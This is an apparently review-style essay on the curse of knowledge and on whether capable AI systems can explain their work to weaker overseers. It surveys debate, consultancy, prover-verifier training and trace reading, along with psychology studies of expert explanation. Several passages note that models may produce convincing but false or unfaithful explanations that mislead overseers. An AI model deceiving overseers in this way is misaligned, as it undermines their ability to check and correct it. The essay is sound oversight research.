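# The curse of knowledge and whether capable AI systems can explain themselves to weaker overseers

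## What the question is and which oversight methods depend on explanation

The curse of knowledge is the failure to set aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person knows or thinks. The name dates to a 1989 article by the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (Conversable Economist, 2020). For example, an expert may explain a subject badly because the hard parts no longer look hard. This matters for artificial intelligence because several proposals for supervising AI systems need a strong model to explain its work to a weaker human or model. If expertise makes explanations worse, those proposals may fail as models improve.

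A recent event in mathematics shows the position such an overseer can be in. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No paper for human readers came with it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Other mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a result that none of them had found or read through.

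Members of the Lean community accepted the proof within a day, after working through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted the week before. He wanted to know if the statement written in Lean really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, if Lean can process the code without errors, if the result at the end is that same statement, and if the proof takes advantage of a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that they ran several proof-checkers over the code. None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

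Most of what AI models produce does not come with a certificate, meaning a formal proof that software can check. OpenAI published 372 results on open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of them, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research mathematics. When a result has no certificate, someone has to read what the model wrote and judge it. Oversight is harder outside mathematics. No proof-checker exists for a medical recommendation or a reading of a contract, so the overseer has little to rely on besides the model's explanation.

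### Why the overseer is the weaker party

Developers train language models partly on human judgment, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people judging the outputs cannot tell true ones from false ones, this training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

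How soon that happens depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that people can demonstrate, such as labeling an image. People cannot perform some harder tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can judge the outcome when they see it. For still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to detect without help. In the board game Go, for example, only someone roughly as strong as the program AlphaZero can judge the quality of its moves.

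Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise systems that outperform them. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contrasts a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, about making good use of limited human oversight, with the one in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), about systems that may surpass their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. An overseer who is only short of time could get the answer right given another week, but one who is less capable than the system could not, and so depends on explanations. Giving the job to an equally strong model only moves the problem, because someone then has to decide whether to trust that model.

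The capability gap is the difference in problem-solving ability between explainer and overseer. Many experiments create an information gap instead, by giving the explainer a story that the overseer isn't allowed to see. The overseer could close that gap by reading the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that very capable AI will probably also differ from people in reasoning and creativity, and that no document will close that gap. The distinction also matters for the analogy with human experts, because the curse of knowledge, strictly speaking, concerns what a person knows, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns what a system can do. Researchers have begun to treat the capability gap as a variable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on how the probability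 of successful oversight changes with the gap.

In 2022 no AI system broadly outperformed people, so researchers had no such system on which to test oversight methods. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called "sandwiching," which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without help from the specialists, who only grade the outcome at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or textbook.

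Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to work through. An answer key replaced the specialists. Participants sometimes accepted confident-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them. Later experiments on consultancy and debate, including those of Michael and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues, are variations on this design.

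### What each method requires of an explanation

Five methods come up repeatedly in this research, and they place quite different demands on the explainer. Most are still laboratory procedures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the overseer questions it before deciding whether to accept the answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a deliberately harsh baseline, in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. In the "open" version that Kenton and colleagues study, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Nobody argues against the consultant, so its explanation and replies must contain whatever the overseer needs to notice a mistake.

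In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the overseer, who acts as judge. The method relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, one debater proposes Alaska for a vacation and the other proposes Bali. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees the full case for either place. An explanation in a debate only has to settle the disputed point in terms the judge can assess.

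In critique, a simpler relative of debate, a model points out flaws in an answer and the overseer decides whether each one is real. The explanation can be far shorter than the solution, but it has to show an error to someone who has just missed it. Irving and colleagues move from critique to debate because a criticism may itself be flawed or too hard to judge.

In prover-verifier training, which takes place before any overseer uses the model, a prover model learns to write solutions that a verifier model, usually a weaker one, can judge. The training has two goals from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct solutions, and soundness means that it rejects incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), with the longer-term aim of giving people grounds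 to trust models more capable than themselves. The prover's explanations have to suit a particular reader, the verifier, whose verdicts shape them.

Finally, an overseer can read the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that reading the trace helps with oversight only if a weaker monitor can spot its gaps and errors. Training mostly rewards correct final answers, so it doesn't guarantee that others can use the trace. Outsiders often cannot read the trace at all, because the companies behind several leading models release only summaries.

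### Teaching, checking and reporting

An explanation may teach the reader to solve similar problems alone, let the reader check the answer, or report how the explainer actually reached it. An explanation achieves some of these aims but not others more often than one would expect.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis works very well for checking the theorem but is almost useless for teaching. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it is therefore not a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. The mathematician Terence Tao draws a milder lesson in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, saying that mathematicians should put less weight on generating proofs and more on digesting them. Both positions concern the purpose of mathematics, but an overseer who only has to decide whether the theorem is true doesn't need the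 insight.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a more modest example. A model produces a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as a certain speaker being free at a certain hour, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, each check finds one with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in the schedule's defense. The organizer accepts the schedule once enough checks have passed to cross a threshold set in advance. She can do this without learning how to build a schedule or how the model built this one. However, the guarantee depends on choosing the requirements at random, and each new task needs its own guarantee. It is hard to see what would provide one for a medical recommendation.

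Whether an explanation accurately reports the model's reasoning is a further question. Zhang and colleagues stress the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, because a model's account of its reasoning can read well and support the answer yet leave out a factor that biased it. A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful, at least in principle. If a model recalls the answer to an exam question from its training data and says so, its report is faithful but teaches the reader nothing and gives her very little to check.

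The curse of knowledge threatens some of these aims more than others. It typically leads an explainer to skip steps, which does serious harm to a learner. Skipped steps hurt someone checking an answer only if the gap could hide an error or if the next step makes no sense without the missing one. In a report of how the model reached its answer, a missing step may not be a fault at all. Roytburg and colleagues describe an extreme in which a compressed trace contains only what the model could not work out internally and omits steps that a weaker reader would need. That trace could be an accurate record that the weaker reader still cannot follow.

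Consultancy, debate, critique and prover-verifier training depend mainly on checking. Trace reading also depends on reporting, particularly when the overseer is looking for signs of bad intent as well as mistakes. None of the five strictly requires the overseer to become a better problem-solver, so evidence from classrooms applies only partly to oversight.

### The argument and its four premises

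The pessimistic argument predicts that methods that need a strong model to explain itself to a weaker overseer will fail, and fail worse as the capability gap widens. A reasonable baseline for judging failure is the overseer's accuracy without any help, which Kenton and colleagues use. A method fails if it leaves the overseer no better than that at telling right answers from wrong ones. The prediction follows only if all four of the premises below are true. If one is false, the argument no longer supports the prediction, although oversight could still break down for other reasons, such as a model having learned to mislead.

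1. People who know more misjudge what others know, and explain worse as a result. There are two claims in that sentence, and a person could accept the first without the second. An expert may overestimate her listeners and still explain better than a novice would, simply because she has more to tell them that is true. Studies in which listeners do as well or better with an expert's explanation would therefore count against the premise, as would evidence that the misjudgment stops mattering once listeners can ask questions.

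2. AI models share the failing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, pose a version of the question when they ask whether highly capable models can perceive what human learners find hard. The premise would be in trouble if models estimated a weaker reader's difficulties accurately, or if their errors did not lean toward their own abilities. A bad explanation is not enough to confirm it. Training that rewards only correct answers could produce the same bad explanation from a model that judges its reader perfectly well.

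3. The failing does not shrink as ability grows. The cleanest test keeps the reader fixed and varies the explainer. If the same weak reader does better with explanations from stronger models, the failing is either shrinking or giving way to something that outweighs it, and the forecast loses its force over that range of ability. A constant tendency would be bad enough for oversight, though, because a fixed fraction of a wider gap is a larger error.

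4. Oversight fails when explanations are poor in this way. What counts against this is an overseer who reaches the right verdict on work she could not follow. The Riemann proof is already such a case, so the premise cannot hold without exception, and the open question is how far the exceptions extend beyond formal mathematics. They would extend a good deal further if an overseer could recover a skipped step by asking for it, or if an opposing model reliably pointed to the step that mattered.

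## The curse of knowledge: definition, measurement and limits

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that people who know more misjudge what others know. Psychologists and economists have measured this tendency since the 1970s and found it repeatedly, but its size varies widely between tasks. One of the best-known effects shrank by more than half when other researchers repeated the experiment.

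### The curse weight

Economists have usually assumed that a well-informed person can work out what a less-informed one will think. A dealer who knows that a used car is faulty, for example, should be able to predict what an unsuspecting buyer would pay for it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, challenged this assumption and expressed the curse of knowledge as a formula.

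Suppose two people are forecasting some quantity X, such as a company's earnings. One has a set of information, I₀. The other has I₁, which contains everything in I₀ and something more. E(X|I₀) is the best forecast of X that anyone could make from I₀, and E(X|I₁) is the best forecast from I₁. The better-informed person now has to predict the other person's forecast. In the model, her prediction is

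ωE(X|I₁) + (1 − ω)E(X|I₀)

The curse weight, ω, measures how far a person's own knowledge pulls her prediction of a less-informed person's forecast away from the actual forecast. It usually lies between 0 and 1. At ω = 0 she predicts the forecast exactly, and at ω = 1 she answers as if everyone knew what she knows.

A rational forecaster would have an ω of 0, by the law of iterated expectations. Since I₁ contains I₀, she can reproduce the uninformed forecast, which her extra information about X does not change. Suppose she sees a die land on six and has to say what value someone who hasn't seen it would expect on average. The answer is 3.5. With an ω of 0.4 she would say 4.5, but hardly anyone would make this mistake, because the uninformed forecast is easy to calculate. The curse becomes a danger when she has to imagine that forecast rather than calculate it.

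The formula cannot represent a capability gap, because two people with the same information have the same best forecast even if one of them reasons better.

### What a skipped step could cost

As a hypothetical example, suppose an explainer leaves a step out of an argument, and the reader has a 0.5 probability of filling it in. The explainer could fill it in every time, so her own probability is 1. If her ω is 0.6, she estimates the reader's probability as 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If she leaves out five such steps, and the reader's success at each is independent, the reader's chance of following the whole argument is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but she estimates it as 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

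The example assumes that the steps are independent, which makes it harsher than many real cases. If a reader who can fill in one step can fill in all five, the true chance of filling in all five is 50%, and the explainer believes it is 80%.

The misjudgment harms the explanation only if it changes what the explainer writes. Suppose she spells out any step she thinks the reader has less than a 0.75 chance of supplying. If she judged the reader accurately, she would spell out all five steps, but at ω = 0.6 she spells out none. If the reader's true chance on each step were only 0.2, she would estimate it at 0.68 and spell out every step, even though her error would be larger (0.48 instead of 0.3). She therefore wrongly omits only steps of middling difficulty, where the reader's chance lies between 0.375 and 0.75. A wider gap between explainer and reader makes the misjudgment worse without necessarily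 making the explanation worse. That would change if ω rose with ability, and with ω above 0.75 she would never spell out any step.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

To measure ω, Camerer and colleagues needed a task in which nobody could calculate what an uninformed person would say. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real companies. Each report covered earnings up to 1979 and the company's prospects for 1980. The students forecast the 1980 earnings and received a dollar for every forecast within 10% of the actual figure.

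Two months later, two groups of nine other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast, so the actual earnings did not affect what an asset paid. Prices still settled between the first group's forecast (ω = 0) and the actual earnings (ω = 1), and the data clearly ruled out both extremes.

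One of the reports, on the chemical company Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this can happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cost the company about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would probably cost it less in 1980. That sentence looks like an obvious clue to a reader who knows the 1980 figure, because 30 cents is almost exactly the increase in earnings, but other readers may pass over it.

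The researchers also gave the prediction task, without trading, to 32 business students at the University of Chicago. The students earned a dollar for each accurate prediction, so the bias persisted even when it cost them money. Thirteen were also told the right answer after every guess, which made no detectable difference. Trading reduced the bias to about half the level seen in these students, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Another 31 Chicago students, who did not know the 1980 earnings, guessed the first group's forecasts without systematic error. The bias therefore probably came from knowing the earnings rather than from a general difficulty with guessing what other students would say.

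Camerer and colleagues attribute the market's effect to the less biased traders, who seemed to know they were less biased and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. A person explaining something alone has nobody less biased to correct her.

Feedback may still reduce the bias, since thirteen people making eight guesses each is a small test. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, found that the bias shrank with experience and with feedback on how others had performed. The disagreement matters for oversight because prover-verifier training amounts to prolonged feedback from the reader.

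An expert who overestimates her audience may be showing an optimism that a novice would share, as the first experiment in the 2006 article illustrates. Fourteen students tried to solve a puzzle within ten minutes, and 99 others, about half of whom knew the solution, predicted how long a solver would take. The solvers spent 422 seconds on average, counting the eight who never finished. Predictors who knew the solution expected 216 seconds, and those who didn't expected 281. Both groups were far too optimistic, and the informed group was more so, as the curse implies. The uninformed group's error was about two-thirds as large as the informed group's, though the sample of solvers is too small to make much of the exact proportion.

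Most people did not expect knowledge to be a handicap. Loewenstein and colleagues let 53 more students choose whether their pay would depend on that of a random predictor who knew the solution or one who did not, and 33 chose the one who knew it. Predictors who knew the solution earned less on average, $1.46 against $1.77 for those who did not. In a second experiment, almost a third of the participants paid for a solution that made their own predictions worse.

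### Hindsight bias

People with hindsight bias overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Camerer and colleagues treat this as the curse of knowledge operating over time, because people with the bias often misjudge the views of their own less-informed earlier selves.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested both kinds of judgment well before the curse had a name. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, describes three experiments with students in Israel. The students read short accounts of events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged the probability of four possible outcomes. Some of the accounts ended with a sentence that presented one of the four as what had really happened.

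In the first experiment, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a probability 10.8 percentage points higher, on average, than students who were not told the outcome. In the second, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the difference was still 9.2 points. In the third, students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. The second experiment measures hindsight bias about oneself, while the third measures the curse of knowledge as Camerer and colleagues later defined it.

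These averages allow a rough estimate of ω. The probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 100%, so the average starting point is 25%, while someone who knows the outcome is at 100%. A shift of 8.7 points out of a possible 75 gives an ω of about 0.12. In the five-step illustration, that would raise the explainer's estimate from the true 3% to only about 5.5%. But ω is about 0.8 if "what the person knows" means her revised opinion of how likely the outcome had been, which had moved by only 10.8 points. Students who knew the outcome made modest errors about the others, but they corrected little of the distortion in their own view.

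Fischhoff also asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in an account was to the outcome. One fact in the Gurkha story was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78 on average. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, close to the 4.28 from students who knew of no outcome. In the third experiment, students expected uninformed readers to see the same pattern of relevance that they saw only because they knew the ending. This is probably as close as the hindsight experiments come to studying explanation, since explaining something requires deciding which facts matter enough to mention.

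Replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two later studies, in 2024 and 2025, failed to reproduce Fischhoff's results. The successful replication concerned people's judgments of what they themselves would have thought, so it supports hindsight bias more directly than the curse of knowledge.

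### Tapped songs and ambiguous sentences

Popular accounts of the curse usually begin with Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford University. Newton gave some participants, the "tappers," a list of 25 well-known songs. Each tapper picked a song and tapped its rhythm for a listener, who tried to name it. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* quotes a retelling in which listeners guessed three of 120 songs, or 2.5%. The tappers had predicted a much higher success rate, usually given as 50% in retellings. Listeners hear only the taps, without the melody that the tapper can hear in her head.

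At face value, those percentages imply an ω of about 0.5, several times the lower estimate from Fischhoff's data. But they compare a forecast with an outcome rather than with the forecast of someone who didn't know the song, so they may include a good deal of the ordinary optimism that Loewenstein and colleagues found among uninformed predictors.

A study by Keysar and Bly separates the curse of knowledge from optimism about listeners more clearly. According to *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on failures of communication, they taught one group that the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and another that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought an uninformed listener would be more likely to choose the meaning it had just learned. Optimism about listeners cannot explain this result, because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

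The illusion of transparency is people's tendency to overestimate how clearly their thoughts and intentions come across. It often accompanies the curse of knowledge, and writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably, but an experiment by Keysar and Henly, reported in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), distinguished the two. Speakers read out ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle," while trying to convey one particular meaning, and then estimated whether the listener had understood. They expected to be understood more often than they were.

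Another 37 people knew the intended meanings and listened to recordings of the speakers. These overhearers did not overestimate how often listeners understood, which suggests that knowledge alone did not cause the speakers' overestimate. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, gives the speakers' average estimate as 72% and the overhearers' as 56%. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, so the true rate was about 61%. The researchers concluded that the act of speaking caused the overestimate. If the same holds for longer explanations, someone who knows the subject but did not write the explanation may judge its clarity better than the author.

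Listeners also overestimate how well they understand. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment in which Chinese speakers thought that Chinese listeners had understood them 70% of the time, and the listeners thought that they had identified the right meaning 85% of the time. The true rate was 44%. This is a problem for any oversight method that relies on the overseer to ask questions, because she can only ask for a missing step if she notices that she has missed something.

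The illusion of explanatory depth is also an error about one's own understanding. People often believe they know how a familiar device such as a zipper works until they try to explain it and find they can say little. Unlike the curse of knowledge, this illusion does not require a second, less-informed person. Even if an explainer judged an overseer's knowledge perfectly, the overseer could overestimate how well she understands the explanation and accept an argument she could not have reconstructed.

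### Vicki's violin

In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported that the curse affects adults even when they reason about a simple story. A girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves it to another container and then rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimate the probability that Vicki will look in each container first when she comes back. She should look in the blue one, because she doesn't know the violin has moved.

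Birch and Bloom asked participants where Vicki would first look for a violin that Denise had moved. Participants who knew it was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it was in some other container. Birch and Bloom found no such effect when Denise had moved the violin to a purple container in a spot Vicki had no reason to check. They concluded that knowledge distorts people's judgment of another person's beliefs when that person might plausibly act in line with it.

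The study was influential, but it had only about 50 people in each condition. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated it seven times with 3,074 participants in total. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Combining the seven experiments, they estimated the effect of knowledge at 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study, and the effect of plausibility at 0.24, compared with 0.65. In the largest experiment, with about 300 people per condition, the two estimates for the red container were 22% and 17%.

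Expressed as a share of the distance to certainty, the original result corresponds to an ω of about 0.14 and the largest replication to about 0.07. Both values are close to the lower estimate from Fischhoff's third experiment and far below the 0.6 in the illustration.

Even the smaller effect may not be entirely a curse of knowledge. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a higher probability than people who did not know where it was, and so did people who read only that Denise had rearranged the containers. Neither group had private knowledge pointing to the red container. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two conflicting viewpoints in mind may interfere with people's answers. They doubt that the effect matters much in everyday life, particularly in conversation, where adults quickly take account of what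 the other person believes.

The replication is good evidence against a large effect on this task, but it is less informative about explanations of difficult subjects. Vicki's view is easy to reconstruct because she saw the violin go into the blue container and saw nothing afterward. An expert predicting where a beginner will get stuck has to imagine much more.

### From predictions to explanations

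Most of these experiments measure predictions about other people, and none of them compares the explanations of people who know more with those of people who know less. Traders priced assets, puzzle predictors guessed a number of seconds, and Fischhoff's students assigned probabilities. Newton's tappers and the speakers in the 2002 study did try to communicate, but only through a rhythm or a fixed sentence, so they could not choose clearer words, give an example or respond to a puzzled look.

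Camerer and colleagues write that the curse makes it difficult for people to convey their expertise. This plausibly extends their results, but they did not test it. A teacher who overestimates her students may still explain every step, out of habit or because a textbook does. Misjudging what less-informed people know also does not always harm them. For example, a used-car seller who assumes buyers can tell that a car is faulty may lower the price, which leaves them better off than if he had known they couldn't.

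To test whether experts explain worse, researchers have to give learners explanations from people with different amounts of knowledge and compare how well the learners do. Some studies of teachers and domain experts have done this.

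## Do human experts explain worse than people who know less?

Researchers have compared the explanations of more and less knowledgeable people on subjects from circuit wiring to heart disease. In one study, learners did worse with experts' explanations than with beginners' on one of two tasks. In the other studies, experts' explanations worked as well or better. There is more evidence that experts misjudge what learners find hard, or leave out steps, than that learners would do better with someone who knows less.

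### Algebra problems and the expert blind spot

The expert blind spot is the tendency of experts to misjudge what novices find difficult because they see a subject the way experts organize it. Nathan, Koedinger, Petrosino and other education researchers developed the idea in studies of mathematics teachers. In *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers to rank a set of problems by how hard students would find them.

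The set contained six types of problem, three in arithmetic and three in algebra. Arithmetic problems required calculating a result, while algebra problems gave the result and required finding the starting number. Both kinds came as a story, an equation in words or an equation in symbols. For example, 4x + 3 = 43 could also appear as a story about finding the price of one concert ticket when four tickets and a $3 booking fee come to $43.

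*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) compared the rankings with the results of two groups of ninth graders (76 and 171 students) who had finished a year of algebra. The students solved fewer than 30% of the equations but more than half of the verbal problems. High school teachers had expected the reverse. They reasoned that equations were "pure math," whereas students would have to translate a story into an equation before solving it. Middle school teachers thought that students would solve the verbal problems in their own ways, without symbols.

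The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The middle school teachers' ranking scored 0.733, which corresponds to putting 13 of the 15 pairs of problem types in the right order. The high school teachers' ranking scored 0.

Middle school teachers had taken less mathematics in higher education, so Nathan and colleagues attribute the high school teachers' less accurate rankings to their greater knowledge. But the two groups also teach different students. Middle school teachers watch children solve problems without algebra every day, and that alone might be enough for them to rank the problems correctly.

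Grossman's study of English teachers, which Nathan and colleagues also discuss, compared six teachers who all knew literature well, only three of whom had trained as teachers. Asked to choose books for an imaginary ninth-grade class, the trained teachers took 78% of their choices from literature for adolescents, while the others took 72% of theirs from the literary canon. The sample is too small to be more than suggestive, but the result suggests that when experts explain badly, the cause is ignorance of learners rather than knowledge of the subject.

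Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, found something similar with 34 trainee teachers and 13 experienced ones. Both groups solved about three-quarters of ten ninth-grade problems under time pressure, then estimated how many students in a class of 30 would solve each. On problems in the usual school format, real ninth graders solved 44%, while the trainees predicted about 60%. If the trainees' own success rate of 79% counts as what they know, that would mean an ω of roughly 0.46. The experienced teachers overestimated by less than six percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

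Thirteen teachers are too few to show that experience removes the blind spot, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In both groups, the estimates followed the teachers' own sense of a problem's difficulty much more closely than they followed the students' results. The experienced teachers had a good idea of how well a class does on average, but not of which problems would cause trouble, which is what someone writing an explanation needs to know.

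Pamela Hinds's 1999 study ties the error more directly to the amount of expertise. People predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a cell phone, such as saving a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Like the teachers' rankings, this result is about predictions, not explanations.

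### Steps that experts no longer notice

An expert can also leave out a step even when she knows exactly what her student lacks. Beginners work through a task deliberately, one step at a time, and can usually remember and describe what they did. With practice, the steps run together and need little conscious attention, which psychologists call automatization. It makes experts faster, but they lose access to some of the steps and can no longer report them.

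Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for recovering such steps. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the recordings with each surgeon, asking about every decision, and the team turned the answers into a checklist.

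While teaching, the surgeons mentioned between 46% and 61% of the 26 essential steps. They explained how to perform only 26% to 50% of the steps, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions, such as judging how hard to push without causing harm. Some of these omissions are probably harmless, since the checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon may think too obvious to mention. The team also had no independent standard for what a complete description contains, and relied on one interviewer.

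Later studies of other operations found gaps of a similar size. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. They omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews afterward, they described 20 of 46 steps without prompting and 31 with it, so a trained interviewer recovered only about two-fifths of the missing steps.

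These omissions do seem to hurt learning. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which instruction based on these interviews had an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. Such courses are often better designed and also have fuller content. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate the two effects, and attributed more of the benefit to the content being more specific.

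None of the surgical studies included less expert surgeons for comparison. A doctor halfway through training might leave out just as much, because she cannot describe a decision she doesn't know she has to make. The omission rates show that experts explain less well than they could, but they don't show that someone who knows less would explain better.

### Learning from experts and from others

*Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) compared experts and beginners as instructors on an electronic circuit-wiring task. Experts gave novices more abstract and advanced instructions, and fewer concrete ones, than beginners did. Novices taught by beginners performed better on the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions than those taught by experts. This is the clearest experimental support for premise 1.

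The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence against the claim that experts explain worse. When the novices moved on to a different task in the same field, those who had learned from experts did better. Hinds and colleagues think the abstract concepts that made the experts' instructions hard to follow also helped the novices carry over what they had learned.

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports a series of studies on advice with 8,693 participants. Most of the studies used Word Scramble, a game in which players have a minute to find words in a four-by-four grid of letters. One hundred people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 then played, and some of them received one adviser's tips after the first round. The advice helped, but tips from the best players helped no more than tips from the others (Association for Psychological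 Science, *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*). An experiment with darts gave a similar result.

Levari and colleagues found something closer to no relationship between how well people played a word game and how good their advice was. If knowing more made people explain worse, the best players should have given the worst advice. The researchers suggest that top performers may overlook fundamentals that have become automatic, as a gifted baseball player might forget to tell a beginner about grip and balance, but they did not test this. They also suggest that the best players gave more tips than readers could act on at once. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that the longer advice might have helped more if readers had had more time to absorb it. Being good at a word game after six rounds also hardly makes someone an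 expert.

The readers' opinions of the advice are more worrying for oversight, because they show that a reader's belief that advice helped her is poor evidence that it did. Readers thought the best players' tips had helped them more, though they didn't know who had written them. The best players had offered more suggestions, and advice with more suggestions seemed more helpful, although it did not help readers more.

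The strongest results in favor of experts come from medicine. Lachner, Gurlitt and Nückles asked cardiologists and fifth-year medical students to explain to novices a case of bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. One typical student's explanation contained 52 concepts in eight unconnected groups, while a cardiologist's contained 24, all linked together. The experts left out more detail, as we would expect from the expert blind spot.

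Lachner and Nückles (2013), in *Experts' Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, tested two explanations by cardiologists and two by medical students on 68 university students who had not yet studied cardiology. Each participant read one explanation while thinking aloud, then answered factual questions and two questions that required them to apply what they had read, such as whether endocarditis can cause a stroke. On the application questions, readers of the cardiologists' explanations scored 5.44 out of 9 on average, and readers of the medical students' explanations scored 3.63. The two groups did not differ significantly on the factual questions.

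The recordings suggest why. About half of the remarks from readers of the medical students' texts restated what they had read, compared with a third for readers of the cardiologists' texts. The cardiologists' readers more often connected the text to things they already knew. They didn't find their texts noticeably easier, and they complained of not understanding about as often as the other readers.

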